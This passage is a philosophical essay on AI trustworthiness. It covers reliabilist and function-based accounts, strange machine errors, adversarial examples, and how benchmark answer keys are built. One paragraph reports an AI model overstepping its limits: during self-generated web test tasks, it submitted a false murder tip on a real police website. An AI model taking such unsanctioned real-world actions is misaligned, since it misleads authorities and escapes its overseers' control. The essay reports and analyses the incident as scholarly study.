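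The charge of incoherence is convincing for present systems, but the charge of negligence is too broad. Nguyen explicitly allows people to test something before they trust it and to keep asking general questions about it afterwards. He imagines a scientist who studies how memory fails but still acts on her own memory of when her doctor's appointment is. Similarly, an engineer could test ropes all week and then climb on one at the weekend without thinking about it.

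A doctor might likewise accept a tool's individual readings while her hospital audits the results every month. The audit would also find bias better than checking each reading would, because bias often shows up only across many cases. But unquestioning trust would be negligent in someone whose job is to catch individual mistakes. The child welfare screeners who use the Allegheny tool, for example, are supposed to decide when to depart from its score. So whether unquestioning trust is negligent depends on the person's role and on who else is checking the tool.

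### Trustworthiness as doing one's job

Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp think that most theories of trustworthiness fail for AI because they start from human psychology. They propose that being trustworthy means being strongly disposed to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. They mean "obligations" in the sense that a heart ought to pump blood, where a heart that doesn't is malfunctioning but not to blame.

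Simion and Kelp distinguish two kinds of function. A thing's design function is what its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Knives, for example, still exist partly because earlier knives cut well. The two functions usually coincide. When they conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one.

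Suppose a developer deliberately writes a cancer diagnosis program that crashes on a common type of tumour. The program does what its developer intended. But people keep making cancer diagnosis programs because they diagnose cancer, and this one fails to do that for a common tumour, so it is not trustworthy. Simion and Kelp think Hawley's account has trouble with this case if a program's commitments come from its design. They also object that Hawley's account allows something to be trustworthy by avoiding commitments altogether, even though a self-driving car that had no commitment to drive anywhere would not be trustworthy.

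On their account, trustworthiness comes in degrees, and the context determines which obligations matter and how strong the disposition must be. They use this to explain why official lists of requirements for trustworthy AI should vary between systems. A credit-scoring system probably ought to be explainable, because people need to know why a lender turned them down. They think a diagnostic system has less need to be explainable to patients, who might not understand a complicated diagnosis even if someone explained it thoroughly.

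The proposal is close to the view that reliability is enough for trustworthiness, but it requires the system to be reliable at its proper job. A program could get 99% of a benchmark right and still be untrustworthy if the benchmark tested something else. Whether a system is trustworthy therefore depends on what its proper job is.

J. Adam Carter thinks Simion and Kelp's account works well for systems with a representational function, which are supposed to represent the world accurately. Examples include systems for cancer diagnosis and face recognition. But YouTube's recommendation system exists to keep people watching, and it has a record of recommending conspiracy theories. If every kind of function counts, this system is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching. Simion and Kelp could avoid this result by counting only representational functions, but that would also unfairly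 exclude AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that solves programming problems.

AlphaCode seems a less damaging case than YouTube, because a program either solves a problem or doesn't, and the person who set the problem wants it solved. Simion and Kelp could perhaps count any function that the people relying on a system share, but that would make trustworthiness depend on people's interests as well as on the system's function.

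Rune Nyrup argues that the account leaves out interests. The person who uses a knife is usually also the one who needs to trust it, so a knife that works well serves her. Many AI systems serve someone other than the person who needs to trust them. A lender may want a credit-scoring system that keeps defaults low overall, and may not mind if it is less accurate for a small minority. If the system is right about 96% of 950 majority applicants but only 70% of 50 minority applicants, its overall accuracy is still 94.7%. It may be doing what the lender wants, but the minority applicants have good reason not to trust it.

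Nyrup proposes an alternative he calls "modest anthropocentrism". He would derive a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice, allowing for how the practice changes when the system joins it. He takes human beings as the standard because AI systems take over parts of human jobs, whereas anthropocentrism usually means doing so without a reason. He does not require the systems to be conscious or morally responsible.

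A medical diagnosis, for instance, helps a patient to consent to treatment and plan her life, so somebody has to explain it to her. A diagnostic program that explains nothing may be acceptable while doctors understand her case well enough to explain it themselves. If they depend on the program so heavily that they lose this understanding, Nyrup says, the program must provide explanations. The same program could therefore be trustworthy in one hospital and untrustworthy in another, even if it is equally accurate in both.

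This view rejects the idea that a test score could be enough, and it gives sensible answers about lenders and hospitals. But it requires someone to decide which norms should govern a practice. Nyrup offers only a sketch, and he admits that some practices partly serve unjust ends, so nobody can infer the right norms just from how people do things now.

### How much of the dispute is about a word

A reliabilist can reply that ordinary speech has never reserved "trustworthy" for people. Nyrup, who is not defending reliabilism, found examples in the Cambridge Dictionary that apply the word to products, data and the results of a statistical method. Fantasy novels describe swords as "trusty" without implying that the swords have good intentions. Nguyen quotes a manual that tells trail runners not to trust wooden bridges. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, goes further and treats trust as a basic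 stance towards people, objects and one's own senses, which comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. She denies that trust is reliance with some further condition added.

Durán and Pozzi regard talk of trustworthy cars as figurative. People may be more likely to take such talk literally when a machine does a human job. Nyrup thinks this risk is a reason to develop better theories of trustworthiness, not to stop using the word for AI.

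The reliabilist seems to be right that "trustworthy" can describe something with no motives, but the word could still mean more than "reliable" in such cases. One of the dictionary's examples refers to the "reliability and trustworthiness" of a company's products, which suggests that the two differ, although the phrase may just be redundant.

Much of the argument would disappear if everyone used "reliable" for a high rate of correct outputs and kept "trustworthy" for something more. Ryan is willing to call AI reliable, and he and a reliabilist could agree on every fact about a particular scanner. Dorsch and Deroy, who would give users reliability scores in place of moral trust, already use the words this way.

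Even if a system were reliable, people would still have to decide whose purposes it should serve. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) write that engineers usually assume a system deserves trust if a technical evaluation shows that it reliably does what it was designed to do. The paper gives the example of a health insurer that uses a certified system to predict a customer's future illnesses, then raises her premium or refuses to cover her. It argues that she could be justified in distrusting the system even if it had every certificate, partly because the insurer has a financial incentive to overestimate her risk. If she knows that the predictions are accurate, she has good reason to believe them, but she may still have good reason to keep her medical records from the insurer. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* allows for this problem by considering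 both how well a system performs and whether the intentions that developers build into it are compatible with those of its users.

Motives also matter because they help people predict what someone will do in new circumstances, which is a reason a reliabilist should accept. The sexist employer earned his good record while the penalties were in force, so it would be a poor guide to his behaviour if the government repealed them. An employer who respected his staff would probably go on treating them well. A test score likewise covers only a stated range of cases. A machine has no goodwill to reassure its users about other cases, so they need some other evidence of why it gets its answers right.

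## The view that counting errors assumes machines err as people do

Rathkopf and Heinrichs think a test score is a poor guide to how good a reason people have to believe a system's outputs, even if having good reason is all that trustworthiness requires and goodwill and commitment are set aside. In their view, an error rate works well enough for human experts because people already know roughly what human mistakes are like, but not what machine mistakes are like.

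### The oncologist and the AI

Rathkopf and Heinrichs first set out the position they want to attack. It concerns machine learning, and they present it in five steps:

1. To call a model trustworthy is just to say that its outputs justify the beliefs people base on them.
2. Testers can accurately quantify how much justification the outputs provide.
3. The quantities they use are free of anthropocentric bias, meaning that they do not take human beings as the standard without a reason.
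4. Calling a model trustworthy therefore need not be anthropocentric.
5. So nobody has any reason left to doubt that trustworthy AI is a coherent goal.

The first three steps are premises, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs reject the second. The quantities they mean are reliability and robustness, which are part of a system's error profile. The profile summarises how often the system errs without describing the errors. A human expert with a long record of predictions has one too. If the profile alone determines how far people should believe an output, the second premise is a version of Goldman's reliabilism.

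For example, they imagine an oncologist who judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and an AI that classifies her as ineligible from the same data. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 990. On the reliabilist reading, the belief that she is ineligible is better justified, and no other fact about the oncologist or the AI matters.

A careful reliabilist would side with the AI here but wouldn't be 99% sure of its answer. On a yes-or-no question, the two can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is evidence that the AI may be wrong. Suppose their errors are independent, so that a case the oncologist gets wrong is no harder than usual for the AI. In 1,000 cases, the AI would be right and the oncologist wrong 0.99 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 49.5 times. The oncologist would be right and the AI wrong 0.01 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 9.5 times. They would disagree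 59 times, and the AI would be right in about 84% of those cases.

Independence is a large assumption, because doctors and machines may well find the same cases hard. This table shows how the answer changes with the number of cases that both get wrong, with the oncologist's errors fixed at 50 and the AI's at 10.

| Cases both get wrong | Disagreements | Disagreements in which the AI is right | Share |
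|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| 0.5 (independent errors) | 59 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 100% |

The two error counts are compatible with any figure from 83% to 100%. Rathkopf and Heinrichs are therefore right that the counts alone don't determine how much to believe the AI about this patient, but the reason is more ordinary than the one they give. The counts leave out another frequency, which testers could measure by giving the oncologist and the AI the same patients. The table does support their case in one way, because the less the machine's errors overlap with the doctor's, the less a user should believe the machine when the two disagree.

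### Roger and the hippopotamus

Rathkopf and Heinrichs take their own reason from Paul Humphreys, who argued in a 2020 talk that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks. Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but very occasionally he looks at a cube and calls it a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought such a glaring mistake would make people doubt whether Roger's beliefs about cubes were well justified, even though it hardly changes his success rate. Image-recognition networks make similar mistakes, so he thought the same doubt should apply to them.

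Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody needs to ask what kinds of mistake lie behind a human expert's record, because healthy people don't make mistakes like confusing a cube with a hippopotamus. A patient who hears that her oncologist is right 95% of the time can guess that most of the errors were in difficult cases. If she interprets a machine's 99% accuracy the same way, she assumes without grounds that the machine errs as a person does. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that even a purely epistemic notion of trustworthy AI, one concerned only with reasons for belief, is anthropocentric.

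The example of Roger is less clear than it looks. If his only mistakes are cubes that he calls hippopotamuses, then he is right every time he says "cube". In the terms used for the hospital screening tool, these mistakes lower his recall but leave his precision at 100%. Anyone holding the photograph would also spot them at once, but might not notice if Roger mistook a slightly oblong box for a cube.

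Roger's howler does undermine the assumption that he was usually right because he knew what a cube looks like, since someone who knows that would not mistake one for a hippopotamus. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes Humphreys as saying that serious errors can undermine the belief that someone "truly knows what they are talking about". Without that belief, people have less reason to expect Roger to do well on photographs unlike those he has seen. The sexist employer's motives mattered for the same reason.

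The claim that everyone who counts a machine's errors assumes they are like human ones is harder to accept. An engineer can measure how often a smoke alarm goes off by mistake without assuming that it errs as people do. The assumption comes in when someone uses the count to justify replacing a person with a machine. Hospitals have built their safeguards around human mistakes, so a second doctor may check the borderline scans but not the obvious ones. A machine that made a fifth as many errors as the doctor could still do more harm if it made them on scans that nobody rechecked.

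### What makes an error strange

Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it meets two conditions, subtlety and radicality. Subtlety means that the error results from changes to the input that people either do not notice or think irrelevant. Radicality means that the error strikes people as radically wrong once they know the right answer.

Their best-known example comes from a 2014 paper by the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues. The researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked almost the same to people, but an image-recognition network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input deliberately engineered to cause a mistake. Adversarial examples need not cause radical errors, and strange errors can happen without anyone intending them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs illustrate the accidental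 kind with ImageNet-A, a collection of ordinary photographs that researchers selected because networks get them badly wrong.

Neither example fits the definition perfectly. Pandas and gibbons are both furry mammals, so confusing them is much less wild than Roger's mistake. The photographs in ImageNet-A have no earlier version that the network got right, so it is hard to say which change to the input caused the error. The definition would cover them if it included any feature of a picture that people think irrelevant, such as the background. Durán mentions a network meant to tell huskies from wolves that relied on snow in the picture, and so mistook a husky in the snow for a wolf.

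Rathkopf and Heinrichs attribute machines' strange errors to differences in how people and machines judge similarity. To a person, an elephant is much more like a hippopotamus than like a cube, so someone who misidentifies an elephant will probably choose another large animal. A network may rank the possibilities differently, and its second choice can therefore look absurd. People also cannot see which inputs will trigger such errors, so Rathkopf and Heinrichs think nobody can anticipate the mistakes without a theory of the patterns in data that cause them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has called for such a theory.

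*The strangest error*, a short reply to Rathkopf and Heinrichs, argues that no theory could predict a network's strange errors without running the network. Such a theory would need a general principle for telling which patterns in past data will continue, and the reply assumes that nobody can justify one. This reasoning seems to rule out predicting when metal will crack, which engineers do without having solved the problem of induction. A theory that predicted only some strange errors would also still be useful. The reply's warning that new strange errors will appear as developers remove the old ones is more persuasive.

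Rathkopf and Heinrichs admit that when a system can answer only "ill" or "healthy", it isn't clear that any mistake could be radical. Their own chemotherapy case is a yes-or-no question, so it is an odd place to look for such mistakes. They expect radical mistakes in systems that choose among hundreds of diagnoses, and imagine an AI that diagnoses meningitis in a patient who has a brain tumour. Some doctors might find even that mistake fairly understandable, since both conditions can cause headaches and vomiting. A wrong yes-or-no answer could perhaps count as radical if the case was easy enough, for example if an AI recommended chemotherapy for someone who had never had cancer.

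Rathkopf and Heinrichs also want hospitals and regulators to explore ways of compensating victims that don't depend on finding someone to blame. They reason that people are usually to blame for harm only if they knew, or should have known, that they might cause it, and no engineer could have foreseen a particular strange error. This doesn't excuse careless testing or hiding the problem from patients. Anyone who knows that strange errors occur can allow for them when deciding how to use a system, even without knowing what the next one will be.

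### How human and machine errors compare

Rathkopf and Heinrichs rely mostly on image classifiers, and the panda example is more than ten years old. Researchers have since compared people's mistakes with those of language models, which learn largely from text that people wrote, and the results are mixed.

Irrelevant text misleads language models. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 of them on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each written with and without an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The passage changed neither the correct answer nor the reasoning needed to reach it. Each model answered every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation, which produced 45,402 scored responses. Average accuracy fell from about 59% to 46% with the passage. All but one of the models did worse, and the worst affected lost 27 percentage points.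 Models that reason at length before answering lost as much as those that don't. On average, the models also rated the problems with the irrelevant passage as easier.

The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show that these errors are strange. A wrong price in an economics problem is much less bizarre than a hippopotamus, and economics students might well be misled by the same passages, which Akimitsu wrote to look relevant.

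In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested people as well as language models. They took descriptions of patients and changed details that should not affect treatment, which gave them 800 texts. In some they swapped or removed the patient's gender, and in others they made the patient sound unsure or added exclamations such as "wow". They also had AI systems turn some cases into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, or into a summary of one. Thirty-six medical students and four language models then answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home.

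Changes of gender and style come close to meeting the first condition for a strange error, since they affected the models' recommendations but mostly not the students'. But the AI-written conversations and summaries changed the students' recommendations about 20% more than the models'. When the students read summaries, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the AI-written texts could have left out or played down important symptoms, so the students may have had good reason to change their answers. The study used GPT-4 and other models that are now old, and it had no answer key, so it measured changes in recommendations but not errors.

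The best evidence that machines err as people do comes from visual puzzles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses data from over 1,700 people and four set-ups of reasoning models on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Solvers see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. To explain each wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program for the correct rule and asked a language model to suggest small edits. They kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the solver's wrong grid.

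The researchers reproduced about half of the wrong answers from people and about half of those from machines. Both groups tended to adopt rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to pick the least common object, but one wrong answer fitted the rule of picking the rightmost object, which worked for the first two examples and failed on the third. On the puzzles that had human-written solutions, the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct programs, while those produced by applying the same method to correct answers were 5% shorter.

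The resemblance is striking, but the method is biased towards finding it. A search that starts from the correct rule and makes a few edits can find only near misses, so any bizarre answers would be in the half that LeGris and colleagues could not reproduce. Studies of reasoning in words have found similar resemblances, with similar limits. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that people and 46 language models made similar mistakes when changing one word in a problem about everyday cause and effect also changed the right answer. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems. Among models that users rated more highly, a larger share of errors matched the fallacies that a psychological theory predicts in people. But the researchers had generated the problems to provoke those fallacies, so the trend may not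 hold for other tasks.

Whether machines err as people do therefore depends on the task, and on some tasks they largely seem to. This weakens the claim that machine errors are generally unlike human ones. But it doesn't justify simply assuming that they are alike, since the medical students and the models reacted to different things.

Systems that act on their own can go wrong in ways that none of these experiments would detect. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was not forwarded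 to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of behaviour as submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have, and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

People sometimes send the police false tips too, but they usually have a motive such as malice or a reward. Hardly anyone would send one just because someone had asked them to try out web pages. The act is radical in Rathkopf and Heinrichs's sense, though no subtle change to the input seems to have caused it. A test that checked only whether the model could complete an online form would have counted the false tip as a success.

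### Putting severity into the score

Rathkopf and Heinrichs infer that because the nature and size of errors matter, nobody can accurately quantify how much justification a model provides. This doesn't follow. They show that a bare count leaves out these differences, but a tester could account for them by weighting the errors, as with missed illnesses in the hospital screening example.

Suppose that 2 of the AI's 10 errors in 1,000 cases are strange, and that each strange error is as bad as *c* ordinary ones. The AI's errors are then as bad as 8 + 2*c* ordinary errors, while the oncologist makes 50 ordinary errors. The totals are equal when *c* = 21, so the AI is the better choice only if a strange error is less than 21 times as bad as an ordinary one. If *s* of the AI's 10 errors are strange, the totals are equal when *c* = 1 + 40/*s*, which is 41 for one strange error and 5 if all ten are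 strange.

So the severity of errors can change the conclusion, but in this example only if it is extreme. A hospital that rejected the AI to avoid two strange errors would accept 40 extra mistakes per 1,000 patients.

In practice, nobody knows *s* or *c* very well. Two strange errors in 1,000 cases are little evidence, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000. If seven of the AI's ten errors were strange, its advantage would vanish at about *c* = 6.7. Rathkopf and Heinrichs could also point out that past strange errors are a poor guide to how bad the next one will be. That justifies wide margins of uncertainty, but people can still estimate both quantities roughly.

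A reliabilist can also object that the weight *c* has nothing to do with whether a belief is justified. Strange and ordinary errors each make one belief false. *c* measures harm, which bears on what people should do. Someone may be justified in believing that a gun is unloaded and still be wrong to point it at a friend. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) separates these questions, arguing that in some high-stakes fields reliabilism does not supply moral justification, which it treats as necessary in addition to justification for belief.

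On this division, the hospital's choice between the oncologist and the AI is partly moral, and the second premise could still be true of belief. Roger's howler threatens that premise only if it is evidence about how he will do on new photographs. If testers had already measured his error rate on a large random sample of the photographs he would be judging, the howler would add little reason to believe or disbelieve him.

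### Durán's reply on rare but serious errors

Humphreys called mistakes like Roger's "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and held that even one can be enough to stop people calling an algorithm reliable. Durán accepts that this is a problem for reliabilists. His example is a face-recognition system that has an excellent record of identifying suspects but then picks out an innocent person. Forensic experts can tolerate an occasional mistake when DNA or other evidence can catch it, but a mistake is much more dangerous when there is no DNA and investigators depend on the algorithm.

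Even so, Durán worries that Humphreys's standard would do more harm than good. All algorithms make errors, and some will be serious, so rejecting an algorithm after one serious error would eventually rule out nearly every useful system. He proposes instead that people ask what caused the error before deciding whether to keep relying on the algorithm.

Some errors are random, as when two parts of a program happen to run in the wrong order or a calculation is rounded differently from one run to the next. Durán calls these "epistemic bad luck" and thinks they do not count against an otherwise reliable algorithm. Systematic errors come from a lasting flaw in the program, its data or the way people use it. To tell the two apart, he suggests running the algorithm at least twice, independently and under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be bad luck. A random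 fault that spoils one run in 1,000 would spoil two runs in a row only about once in a million.

When an algorithm makes systematic errors, Durán looks for a fault in the evidence that led people to call it reliable. He divides this evidence into technical, scientific and social indicators. Sometimes an indicator is inadequate because it holds only in certain circumstances. For example, a face-recognition system that works well on uncovered faces may misidentify people wearing surgical masks. Durán thinks users should then suspend their confidence in the system until the masks come off or engineers adapt it, much as people stop relying on their eyesight in fog until it clears.

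Durán calls an indicator incorrect when it was the wrong basis for confidence all along. Accuracy was almost the only reason to trust the network that sorted faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Durán says people may keep using an indicator until a better one becomes available that would make them give up their belief in the output. They must then switch, in this case to criteria that draw on theories of why people commit crimes.

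Indicators can also be missing because nobody thought to check something. NarxCare, a system that flags patients who may be misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Technical rules are little help in finding such gaps, so Durán wants doctors, scientists and other affected groups to find them through debate. These groups may overrule an earlier verdict on the system. He would reserve such scrutiny for critical outputs, because checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the system.

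These are sensible ways to respond after someone notices a serious error. But they often preserve the claim that the algorithm is reliable by narrowing the range of cases to which the claim applies. Durán writes that NarxCare was reliable in every case except Kathryn's. He also thinks that BenevolentAI, the system that suggested an arthritis drug for COVID-19, remains reliable for everyone except patients with poor immunity. Any system would count as perfectly reliable if we excluded every case it gets wrong.

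Narrowing the range of cases is legitimate only if people can tell in advance which ones to leave out. They can do this for masks, and for pet owners once somebody has spotted the problem, but not for strange errors, because people either overlook the features that cause those errors or consider them irrelevant. Durán's reply therefore works best for serious errors with a recognisable cause, which are not the ones that trouble Rathkopf and Heinrichs most.

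### Rerunning a model that repeats its mistakes

Another problem with running the algorithm again is that many trained models are deterministic, so they always give the same output for the same input. If such a model labels the altered panda a gibbon once, it will do so every time. By Durán's test, all its errors are therefore systematic, including the trivial ones. That is correct, since the cause lies in the model, but it means that only errors from outside the model, such as hardware faults, can count as bad luck.

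Durán requires only similar conditions, so a tester might vary the input a little. This makes the test worse at catching strange errors. The original photograph of the panda is extremely similar to the altered one, but the network classifies it correctly. A tester who reran the network on the original would see the mistake disappear and might attribute it to chance, when it actually depended on details people cannot see.

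Language models create the opposite difficulty because they often choose their words partly at random. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question in one run out of five, someone who sees that answer and asks again will get a harmless one four times out of five. Staff at a busy hospital could easily conclude that an error must be random if it fails to recur, though Durán does not claim this.

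In the economics experiment, Akimitsu ran each question five times at "temperature zero", a setting meant to remove most of this randomness, but the answers still changed an average of 0.6 to 0.7 times across the five runs. Models with no reasoning mode tended to repeat one wrong answer, while reasoning models tended to vary their answers. Yet the irrelevant passages harmed both types about equally. A tester who relied on reruns to classify errors could therefore call the same weakness systematic in one model and random in another.

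One of Durán's reviewers pointed out that people can't always repeat a run. In 1996 an Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, which engineers had reused from the Ariane 4, tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal speed in a space too small to hold it. Durán answers that the indicator was incorrect, because the software's success on the older rocket was no evidence that it could handle the new one's flight path. His answer is convincing, but it relies on understanding what went wrong, and a rerun adds nothing to it.

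### Humphreys's limit on strangeness

Humphreys instead proposed keeping reliabilism but refusing to call a model reliable if its errors could be too strange. He wanted scientists to turn their judgements of similarity into a measure of distance between possible answers, on which "elephant" would be close to "hippopotamus" and "cube" far from both. Let *g*(*X*) be the model's output for an input *X*, and let δ be the greatest distance from the right answer that the relevant scientific community will accept. A model then counts as reliable only if *g*(*X*) is within δ of the right answer for every input *X*. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider an ethical version, on which hospitals should use only models that meet this limit.

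They find the idea appealing but raise two objections. The first is that nobody could know for certain that a model meets the limit, because testers can try only some of the possible inputs. Testers could say that they had found no error larger than δ so far, but careful testers already do that, and models still surprise them. A single exception would disprove a claim about every possible input, whereas an estimated error rate, which also rests on a sample, can still be accurate after an occasional unexpected error. In principle, mathematicians could prove such a universal claim about a fixed program instead of sampling, but they would first have to define the right answer for every input it could receive.

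Their second objection is that a strict limit would rule out accurate models with a few strange errors in favour of less accurate models with none. In the earlier example, it would reject an AI with 10 errors per 1,000, two of them strange, and accept one with 50 ordinary errors. That is the right choice only if *c* is above 21. Developers could also meet the limit by removing labels, without improving the model. For example, a classifier that can only answer "cube" or "box" will never label anything a hippopotamus, even when shown one.

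The limit also depends on human judgements, since δ is a distance on a scale that people construct from what seems similar to them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs's definition of strange error depends on such judgements too, because it refers to what people notice, what they think irrelevant and what strikes them as radically wrong. They can reconcile this definition with their criticism of anthropocentrism by saying that they object only to taking people as the standard without a reason. Their reason here would be that people have to use the outputs and catch the mistakes, so it matters which mistakes people would never expect.

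That defence makes the strangeness of an error depend on who is judging it. A radiologist would notice changes to a scan that most patients would miss, so an error could seem strange to a patient but ordinary to her doctor. The defence also implies that a stranger error isn't always more harmful. A photo app that files a cube under "hippopotamus" does less damage than a doctor's understandable failure to see a tumour. And if scientists revised their view of which diseases resemble each other, that would change which models pass Humphreys's test, even if the models' answers stayed the same.

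## The view that the correct answers are themselves human standards

Counting a system's errors requires an answer key, and people usually write it. Critics of benchmarks therefore argue that a score measures how often a system agrees with certain people, which may differ from how often it is right. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviews about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. It says that people always take part in creating the answer key, even when a computer runs the whole test, and that every benchmark rests partly on decisions about values.

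### How an answer key is made

A company that wants to test whether an AI system can detect hate speech first has to decide what hate speech is, which categories to use and where to collect examples. Benchmark makers often explain such decisions poorly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. Nearly half came with neither an argument nor evidence that they measured it.

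Next, the company needs people to label the examples. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling and found that the labels depend heavily on who the labellers are. People are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group, for instance. Labellers who fear losing their pay may also guess what the client wants instead of giving their own view. Many labellers now only check labels that a machine has suggested. Munir and colleagues say that these labellers tend to accept any plausible suggestion, so part of a supposedly human answer key comes from a machine.

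Labellers often disagree, and someone has to decide which label goes into the answer key. Many benchmark makers take a majority vote, while medical researchers often call in another expert. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two specialists independently classified each patient's gum disease from the full chart and X-rays. They disagreed about 12 patients, settled 5 of these cases by discussion, and left the other 7 to a third specialist, whose verdict was binding. For data-protection reasons, the third specialist saw only the written summaries that the language models would receive, and so decided the most disputed cases with less information than the first two had.

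Other researchers reduce disagreement by choosing whose labels to keep. In *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding*, five surgeons assessed bleeding in 60 images from spine operations. The average overlap between two surgeons' markings was 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used only the three most consistent surgeons' markings as the answer key, which raised the overlap to 0.78. Choosing surgeons for their consistency would raise the figure anyway, so the increase doesn't show that the other two were wrong.

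Finally, someone needs a rule for deciding whether an output matches the key. A strict rule may reject good answers. In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, two experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer. They agreed on 326 answers, an adjudicator settled 143 more, and the researchers dropped the remaining 31. The experts' answers were interchangeable in 39% of the adjudicated cases, and the disagreement was clinically significant in only 8%. A rule that demanded identical answers would have treated all these differences as equally serious. A loose rule can be worse. Munir and colleagues point out that BLEU, which compares the wording of two texts, barely penalises a radiology report for saying "yes" where it should say "no".

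### Three ways for a standard to be human

A radiologist who labels a scan "no tumour" may be wrong, and surgery may later prove it. Whether there is a tumour doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so the objection to an answer key made of such labels is only that it may contain mistakes. Even a few mistakes can matter. If a system matches the key on 95% of yes-or-no questions, and the key is right on 97%, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from 92%, if it repeats all the key's mistakes, to 98%, if it repeats none.

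Other standards are judgement-dependent, meaning that matching what people judge is what makes an answer correct. If nearly everyone finds a joke offensive after thinking about it, no laboratory test could show that they were all mistaken. Critics are right that the answer key merely records human opinion in such cases, but it is hard to see what else it should record, and the important question is whose opinion to use. It isn't always clear which standards are judgement-dependent. Many philosophers think that everyone could be wrong about whether an act is morally permissible, and on that view even a key that everyone agreed on could contain moral mistakes.

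Human performance can also be the standard for judging a score. If a company says its system diagnoses cancer better than the average doctor, the doctors' performance determines what counts as impressive, even if later surgery established every correct diagnosis. A badly chosen group of doctors would make this comparison misleading without changing which of the system's answers were right. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that a system can be human-level without being human-like. It is human-level if it scores as well as people do, and human-like if its errors and doubts also resemble theirs.

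A single benchmark can combine these standards. One example is a test for electrographic status epilepticus, a dangerous state of prolonged seizure activity that doctors diagnose from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Under American guidelines, a recording qualifies if a seizure lasts ten minutes or if seizures take up at least a fifth of any hour. Specialists chose those thresholds and could have chosen others, but how long a seizure lasted is a matter of fact that a doctor can get wrong.

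### What a majority vote can fix

One way to reduce mistakes on factual questions is to ask several people. Suppose three labellers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time.

Voting helps much less if every labeller gets some of the same questions wrong. In this table, each labeller is still right on 90% of all questions, but those questions account for a growing share of the mistakes.

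| Questions that mislead everyone | Majority of three is right | Majority of a very large group is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

If 10% of questions mislead every labeller, a thousand labellers do no better than one. A system that was always right would then score 90%, while one that copied every human mistake would score 100%. There is a real risk that language models will copy these mistakes, because they learn largely from text that people wrote.

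Some evidence suggests that labellers' mistakes cluster. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 pairs of sentences for which four people had judged whether the second followed from the first. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous pairs as for the others. The researchers identified ambiguous pairs partly from the labels themselves, which exaggerates the link. But their comparison could not detect a mistake that everybody made, because the consensus would contain it too.

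### Items on which people disagree

Suppose 60% of people would call a comment offensive, so a benchmark counts "offensive" as the correct answer. A system that gives this answer gets full marks, even though 40% of people disagree with it. If every item in the benchmark were like this, a system could score 100% without anyone agreeing with all its answers.

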